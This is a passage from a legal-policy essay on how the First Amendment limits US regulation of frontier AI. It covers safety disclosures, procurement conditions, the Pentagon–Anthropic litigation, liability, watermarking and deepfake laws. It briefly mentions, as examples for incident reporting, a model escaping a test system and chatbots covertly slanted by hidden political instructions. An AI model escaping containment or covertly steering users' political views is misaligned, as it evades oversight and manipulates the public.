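If the Ninth Circuit applies *Zauderer*, other states and Congress can write factual disclosure rules with more confidence. If it applies *Central Hudson*, they will have to explain why they need each item. A ruling that the summaries are not commercial speech would be the most serious setback, because even rules requiring factual reports about AI products would face strict scrutiny. But because the appeal is about a preliminary injunction, the court could decide it without settling whether the law is constitutional.

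A recent ruling on climate reports suggests that courts will treat required disclosures differently depending on the type of information. In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It temporarily blocked rules on reporting other indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Companies can measure their own emissions more directly than they can predict how a changing climate will affect their finances.

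### Facts and judgments in AI safety reports

Frontier safety reports contain both facts and predictions. The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish a new model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. A developer could report as a fact that its model completed a simulated cyberattack in three of ten attempts. Experts disagree on predictions about whether the model poses a catastrophic risk, so a company might object to publishing one.

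The required safety framework falls in between. Under California's SB 53, companies choose their own risk thresholds, so the state can argue that it is making them publish their own policies, not the state's opinions. A federal law that set minimum requirements could put the government's views into those policies. But the government should still have a stronger case than in *X Corp.*, because these reports would be about a company's own product, while the social media reports in that case were about controversial speech by other people.

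Requiring developers to report privately to officials would not remove every constitutional objection. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to California's required risk assessments for online services used by children, even though the assessments went only to the state, on request. Requirements to report actual events should be easier to defend, because a developer can tell officials that its model escaped a test system without estimating how likely a disaster is.

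Of all disclosure rules, one on political slant would be the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A state that made companies rate how biased their chatbots are would force them to take a position on a question that divides the political parties. A company could more easily disclose that it had told its chatbot to argue against universal basic income, because it would not have to call that instruction biased. But under *NIFLA*, it could still argue that the subject was too controversial for the *Zauderer* test.

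## Policy tools that remain under each legal limit

Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects model output and weights, so Congress has to draft a national standard without knowing which parts courts will uphold. Courts might treat both output and weights as fully protected speech. They might accept security rules based on what a model can do, such as break into a network, but reject rules based on what it tells people. Or they might give the government broad power to regulate, perhaps by agreeing with Salib that output is not protected speech.

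| What courts decide | Tools for security harm | Tools for discourse harm |
|---|---|---|
| Output and weights are fully protected | Purchasing conditions; rules against theft of weights; reports of actual incidents; liability when a model breaks into a computer; perhaps a narrow ban on help with mass-casualty weapons | Purchasing conditions for the government's own chatbots; laws on fraud, defamation and fake intimate images; official corrections; voluntary labels |
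| Capability-based security rules are valid, but content rules are not | All of the above, plus a short mandatory review of hacking ability, limits on publishing the most dangerous weights, and an emergency order with quick court review | All of the above, plus perhaps hidden marks in synthetic media |
| The government has wide room | All of the above, plus licensing before release, limits on dangerous answers, and liability for them | All of the above, plus visible labels, limits on what election tools may generate, and disclosure of a chatbot's political instructions |

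Even full speech protection would leave the government a fair number of security tools, because stealing weights and hacking a hospital are not speech. The middle outcome seems most likely, because courts have let the government regulate software based on what it does, while Mendez and Stras both rejected election rules. A ban on weapons instructions might still survive, since *Holder* upheld a content-based ban.

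The most permissive outcome would affect public discourse less than the table suggests. A chatbot's answer might lose First Amendment protection, but a person who posts that answer online is still speaking, so a law against the post would face the usual constitutional tests.

Congress can prepare for the possibility that a court will strike down part of a law by keeping its parts separate. Suppose developers had to pass a single review covering both hacking and election misinformation. A court that rejected the election part would have to decide whether Congress would have wanted the hacking review on its own, and it might suspend the whole review in the meantime. Congress would avoid both problems by requiring two reviews and including a clause that keeps each in force if a court strikes down the other.

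### Conditions on federal purchasing

The government can set terms for the AI it buys, as any customer can. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognized safety evaluation, and stop buying products that rely on them for sensitive work. Evaluators would test each system as deployed, with its safeguards on. A developer could refuse the evaluation, but it would lose federal customers.

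*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, describes a similar scheme for protecting models against theft and misuse. The scheme would extend FedRAMP, the program that clears cloud services for federal use. Outside assessors would check developers, and the government could suspend or revoke an authorization. The researchers rate the scheme "medium" for both security and likely compliance. They rate mandatory standards "high" on both, but also as the greatest burden on industry. These ratings are judgments based on interviews and seven existing compliance programs, not measurements of how AI developers behave.

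Some developers will accept demanding checks to win federal work. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But purchasing terms do not bind a developer that sells nothing to the government, such as DeepSeek, and very strict terms could drive other developers away.

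Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not use a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right, even if it could have withheld the benefit. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required groups receiving federal AIDS funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court did so because Congress could decide what its program would pay for but could not use the money to control what the groups said outside the program.

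By the same reasoning, the tax agency could buy a chatbot that refuses to discuss candidates, but it could not require the vendor's public chatbot to refuse too. On its face, the "woke AI" order stays within this limit because it applies only to agencies' purchases. The limit is harder to apply when the government and the public use the same model, since retraining it for the government would change the answers everyone gets. A vendor can avoid this by offering a separate government version, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov.

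Security conditions raise fewer problems of this kind. If an agency requires a vendor to guard its model's weights, the protection also covers the public version, but the vendor does not have to change what it says.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 a contract dispute tested how much pressure the government can put on a supplier. Defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under terms that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

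On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. He also warned he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats seem hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the government to use and the second implies that the government needs it.

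Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company, even on unrelated work. The Pentagon then made formal designations under two procurement statutes. As AEI explains, the use of two statutes is partly why the dispute went to two courts, which reached different results.

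In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. Once Anthropic showed that its public criticism was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same without the criticism, and Lin thought it had failed to do so. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and the Pentagon complained in a memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

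Lin also distinguished the government's powers as a customer from its powers as a regulator. The Pentagon can choose another vendor, but forbidding its contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work goes well beyond choosing what to buy.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In the free-speech ruling, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, even though the company had argued for limits on AI for years.

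The timing fits both explanations, because Anthropic rejected the term and criticized the government's position in the same public statement. The breadth of the penalty is better evidence, because a customer worried about military software has no obvious reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for its payroll. That supports Lin's view of the wider ban, though it is weaker evidence about the narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit reviewed.

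The statutory ruling may matter more for other developers. The 2018 act covers the risk that someone could "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as intended. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that good intentions make no difference. Every developer that updates its model also shapes the model's behavior, so the Pentagon could use this reading of the act against almost any vendor that refused one of its terms.

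Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point, reading the act as aimed at deceptive conduct such as sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had discussed a different threat. The two decisions conflict less than their results suggest, because the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute, which defines the risk more narrowly.

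An official who wanted to influence a model's political answers could try to exploit the ruling by writing the demand into a contract and treating a refusal as a business matter. A court should still examine what the contract term requires. Permission to use a model for any lawful purpose mainly concerns what the customer may do with it, whereas a demand that the vendor's public chatbot praise the president would plainly concern speech.

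The designation can also have effects beyond its formal scope. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely. Even this much pressure did not make Anthropic accept the term before the deadline, so the episode is not good evidence that purchasing power can change a determined developer's policy.

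On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

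### Liability for foreseeable harm

Under liability law, a developer can release a model without permission but must pay damages if the developer's carelessness hurts someone. In a negligence case, the victim usually has to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury. A statutory duty of care, like the one in the Senate negotiators' bill, would make the first two easier to show.

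Suppose a $2 billion safeguard would cut the chance of a $650 billion catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. A reasonable developer would add it, because it would reduce the expected loss by $6.5 billion. But if the developer is worth only $100 billion, that is roughly the most it can lose in court. The safeguard would then reduce the developer's own expected loss by $1 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit alone would not justify the cost.

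Insurance could close part of this gap. Under the Price-Anderson Act, owners of large nuclear reactors must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared pool. Together these provide about $16 billion, and in return the law caps the owners' liability. A fund of that size for AI developers would cover only a small part of a $650 billion loss, but insurers would have a reason to inspect developers' safeguards before any harm occurred.

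Some evidence suggests that lawsuits lead companies to change their products. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to minors in November 2025, after Megan Garcia and other parents had sued. Regulators and legislators were also pressing the company, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason.

Free-speech law limits liability too, because a court that awards damages is using government power. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable for errors in a mushroom guide after two people who relied on it needed liver transplants. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help murderers.

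If a patient sued a developer over a model's careless medical advice, the developer would cite *Winter*, and the patient would answer that a chatbot's tailored advice, unlike a printed book, is a product or service. The free-speech defense is much weaker when a company sues because an AI agent broke into its computers, since that suit is over the agent's actions rather than its speech.

Liability does little about most discourse harm, because a false story about an election usually has no identifiable victim who could sue.

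If Congress sets a federal standard, it will also have to decide how much compliance should count in court. ARI opposes even a presumption that a compliant company was careful. A reasonable compromise would let juries consider compliance as evidence without requiring them to give it special weight. A company that passed every test but ignored a later warning could still be liable.

### Labels and provenance marks

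A provenance mark shows where a file came from. A generator can attach cryptographically signed metadata recording how a picture was made, or hide a watermark in the pixels or sound. Software can then detect the mark, and a platform can show viewers a label.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to put machine-readable marks in synthetic text, images, audio and video, as far as technically feasible. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial, although satire and art need only a notice that does not spoil the work. AI-generated text on matters of public interest also needs disclosure, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

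These duties began to apply on August 2, 2026. EU negotiators had agreed in May to give generators already on the market until December 2, 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, which makes the marking system too new to judge.

In an October 2025 test, the Washington Post uploaded a fake video with signed metadata to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was fake, and it put the notice in the description. Screenshots and re-recordings also remove metadata. Watermarks can survive more editing, but someone using a downloadable model can often turn them off.

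Labels are also less effective against persuasion than against fakery. In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues (2025), about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments moved opinion by nearly 10 points on average, and telling people that an AI had written them made no significant difference. This is only partly a failure, because a reader can reasonably accept a good argument from a machine. A label is more useful on a fake recording of a governor, which misleads viewers about what happened.

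Labelling only some fakes may even mislead people, who could take an unlabelled one for a real recording. Marking genuine material may therefore be more valuable. If election offices and news organizations signed their videos, voters could confirm that a real announcement was genuine even if forgers didn't label their fakes.

A US law would have the best chance of surviving a court challenge if it required companies that run large AI generators to put hidden marks in their output. A mark that only software can read does not interrupt a parody or force its maker to discuss politics. Large visible labels on political videos would face the objection that helped defeat California's AB 2839.

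### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress has had more success with a law against one specific act. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI-made fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if a minor. For fakes of adults, prosecutors must also show that the image is not a matter of public concern and that the publisher intended or caused harm.

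Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to run a removal system. After a victim sends a signed request identifying the image, the platform has 48 hours to remove it and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty and can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

An experiment from before the act suggests that a legal duty affects whether platforms remove such images. Qiwei and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nude images on the social network X. They reported half as copyright violations, which federal law gives platforms a strong reason to remove, and half under X's own policy on nonconsensual nudity. X removed all of the first group within 25 hours and none of the second in more than three weeks.

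The removal system is also open to abuse. Platforms risk a penalty for wrongly leaving an image up but are immune from liability if they remove a lawful one in good faith. The act gives the person who posted an image no formal way to object and sets no specific penalty for false requests. Trump told Congress in March 2025, partly as a joke, that he planned to use the law himself because of how people treated him online. A politician could request the removal of satire, and a small platform with 48 hours to decide might comply.

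The number of removals could rise because victims are getting help or because platforms are deleting lawful material, so the commission would need to publish more than that number for the public to judge enforcement since May. Independent reviewers could check a sample of requests to show how often each happened.

The act is a useful model for discourse rules because it depends on consent and on what an image shows, not on whether a political claim is true. Congress could write similar laws against cloning an official's voice to announce false polling hours. Extending the 48-hour removal system to "election misinformation" would be much worse, because platforms would have to rule on disputed political claims within two days.

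### Informal pressure on companies

Officials can also ask a company to limit a release. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 after a government request, without a hearing or a new law, so requests can work. They are useful when officials learn of a serious danger that existing law does not cover, and a company may prefer a quiet request to a public order.

The main limit comes from *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it helped weaken gun groups by refusing to insure them. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a speaker and try to persuade others to stop dealing with it, but they may not use threats to make a private company punish or suppress speech.

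Courts look at the official's power over the company, the wording and tone of the request, whether it mentions bad consequences, and whether the company took it as a threat. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some of their chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey had investigative powers and suggested that the answers might be deceptive business practices. His demand looks closer to a threat than a senator's angry speech would, although a court would also consider how the companies responded.

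A request to delay a model because it can hack power stations is different, since the official is not trying to suppress an opinion. *Vullo* would help the developer only if the developer could show that the security concern was a pretext.

Even a good claim can be hard to win. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a suit over federal pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not tie their injuries to particular government requests. The National Rifle Association lost again in 2025, when an appeals court gave Vullo immunity from damages because earlier cases had not made the law clear enough. AI users would face similar problems because they rarely know why a chatbot has stopped answering a question. The developer may not want to sue an agency that regulates it.

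Congress could require agencies to record every request they make to delay a model's release or change its answers, and to publish the record within, say, 60 days. Officials could redact technical details that would help an attacker. Agencies could still make urgent requests, and courts would have evidence they now lack.

### Whether release standards should cover public discourse

None of these tools covers everything people mean by harm to public discourse. Honest mass persuasion breaks none of these laws, and a company that quietly biases its chatbot toward one political party may not break any either. Supporters of including discourse harm in a release standard can fairly argue that omitting it leaves a potentially serious harm without a rule.

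OpenAI's list of severe risks for a federal framework includes cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and AI systems that speed up their own development, but not harm to public discourse. ARI would let federal law displace state rules only on cyber risks, weapons and loss of control, so states could still experiment with laws on deepfakes or chatbots. Those laws would face the same First Amendment limits as federal ones.

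The strongest argument for including discourse harm is that a very popular chatbot could be covertly slanted, and few foreign influence campaigns could match its developer's reach. Velez and colleagues estimated a small and uncertain effect of about 1 percentage point. If that effect were real and half of a state's 4 million voters used such a chatbot, about 20,000 of them would change their answer.

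A release test would be a poor way to catch political instructions, because a company could pass a neutrality test and add them later. Grok made its claims about South Africa long after its release, when someone changed the instructions that xAI gives the model. Regular outside testing would work better, perhaps with a duty to disclose deliberate political instructions, though a court could strike down that duty under *NIFLA*.

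Including discourse harm in a release standard would also give officials a reason to examine a model's politics while its developer waited to sell it. They might never need to demand a change, because a developer that had seen a rival's model delayed could make its own chatbot friendlier to the administration before submitting it. Nobody outside the company would know. That danger seems larger than the benefit of a test that a company could evade so easily, so it makes sense to leave discourse harm out of the release decision and address specific deceptions in separate laws.

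The government can still study the remaining harm without restricting speech. It could pay independent researchers to repeat the hidden-persuasion experiment every year with new models and several policies, and publish the results. If effects in ordinary use approached those of an open conversation, the case for a disclosure law would be much stronger.
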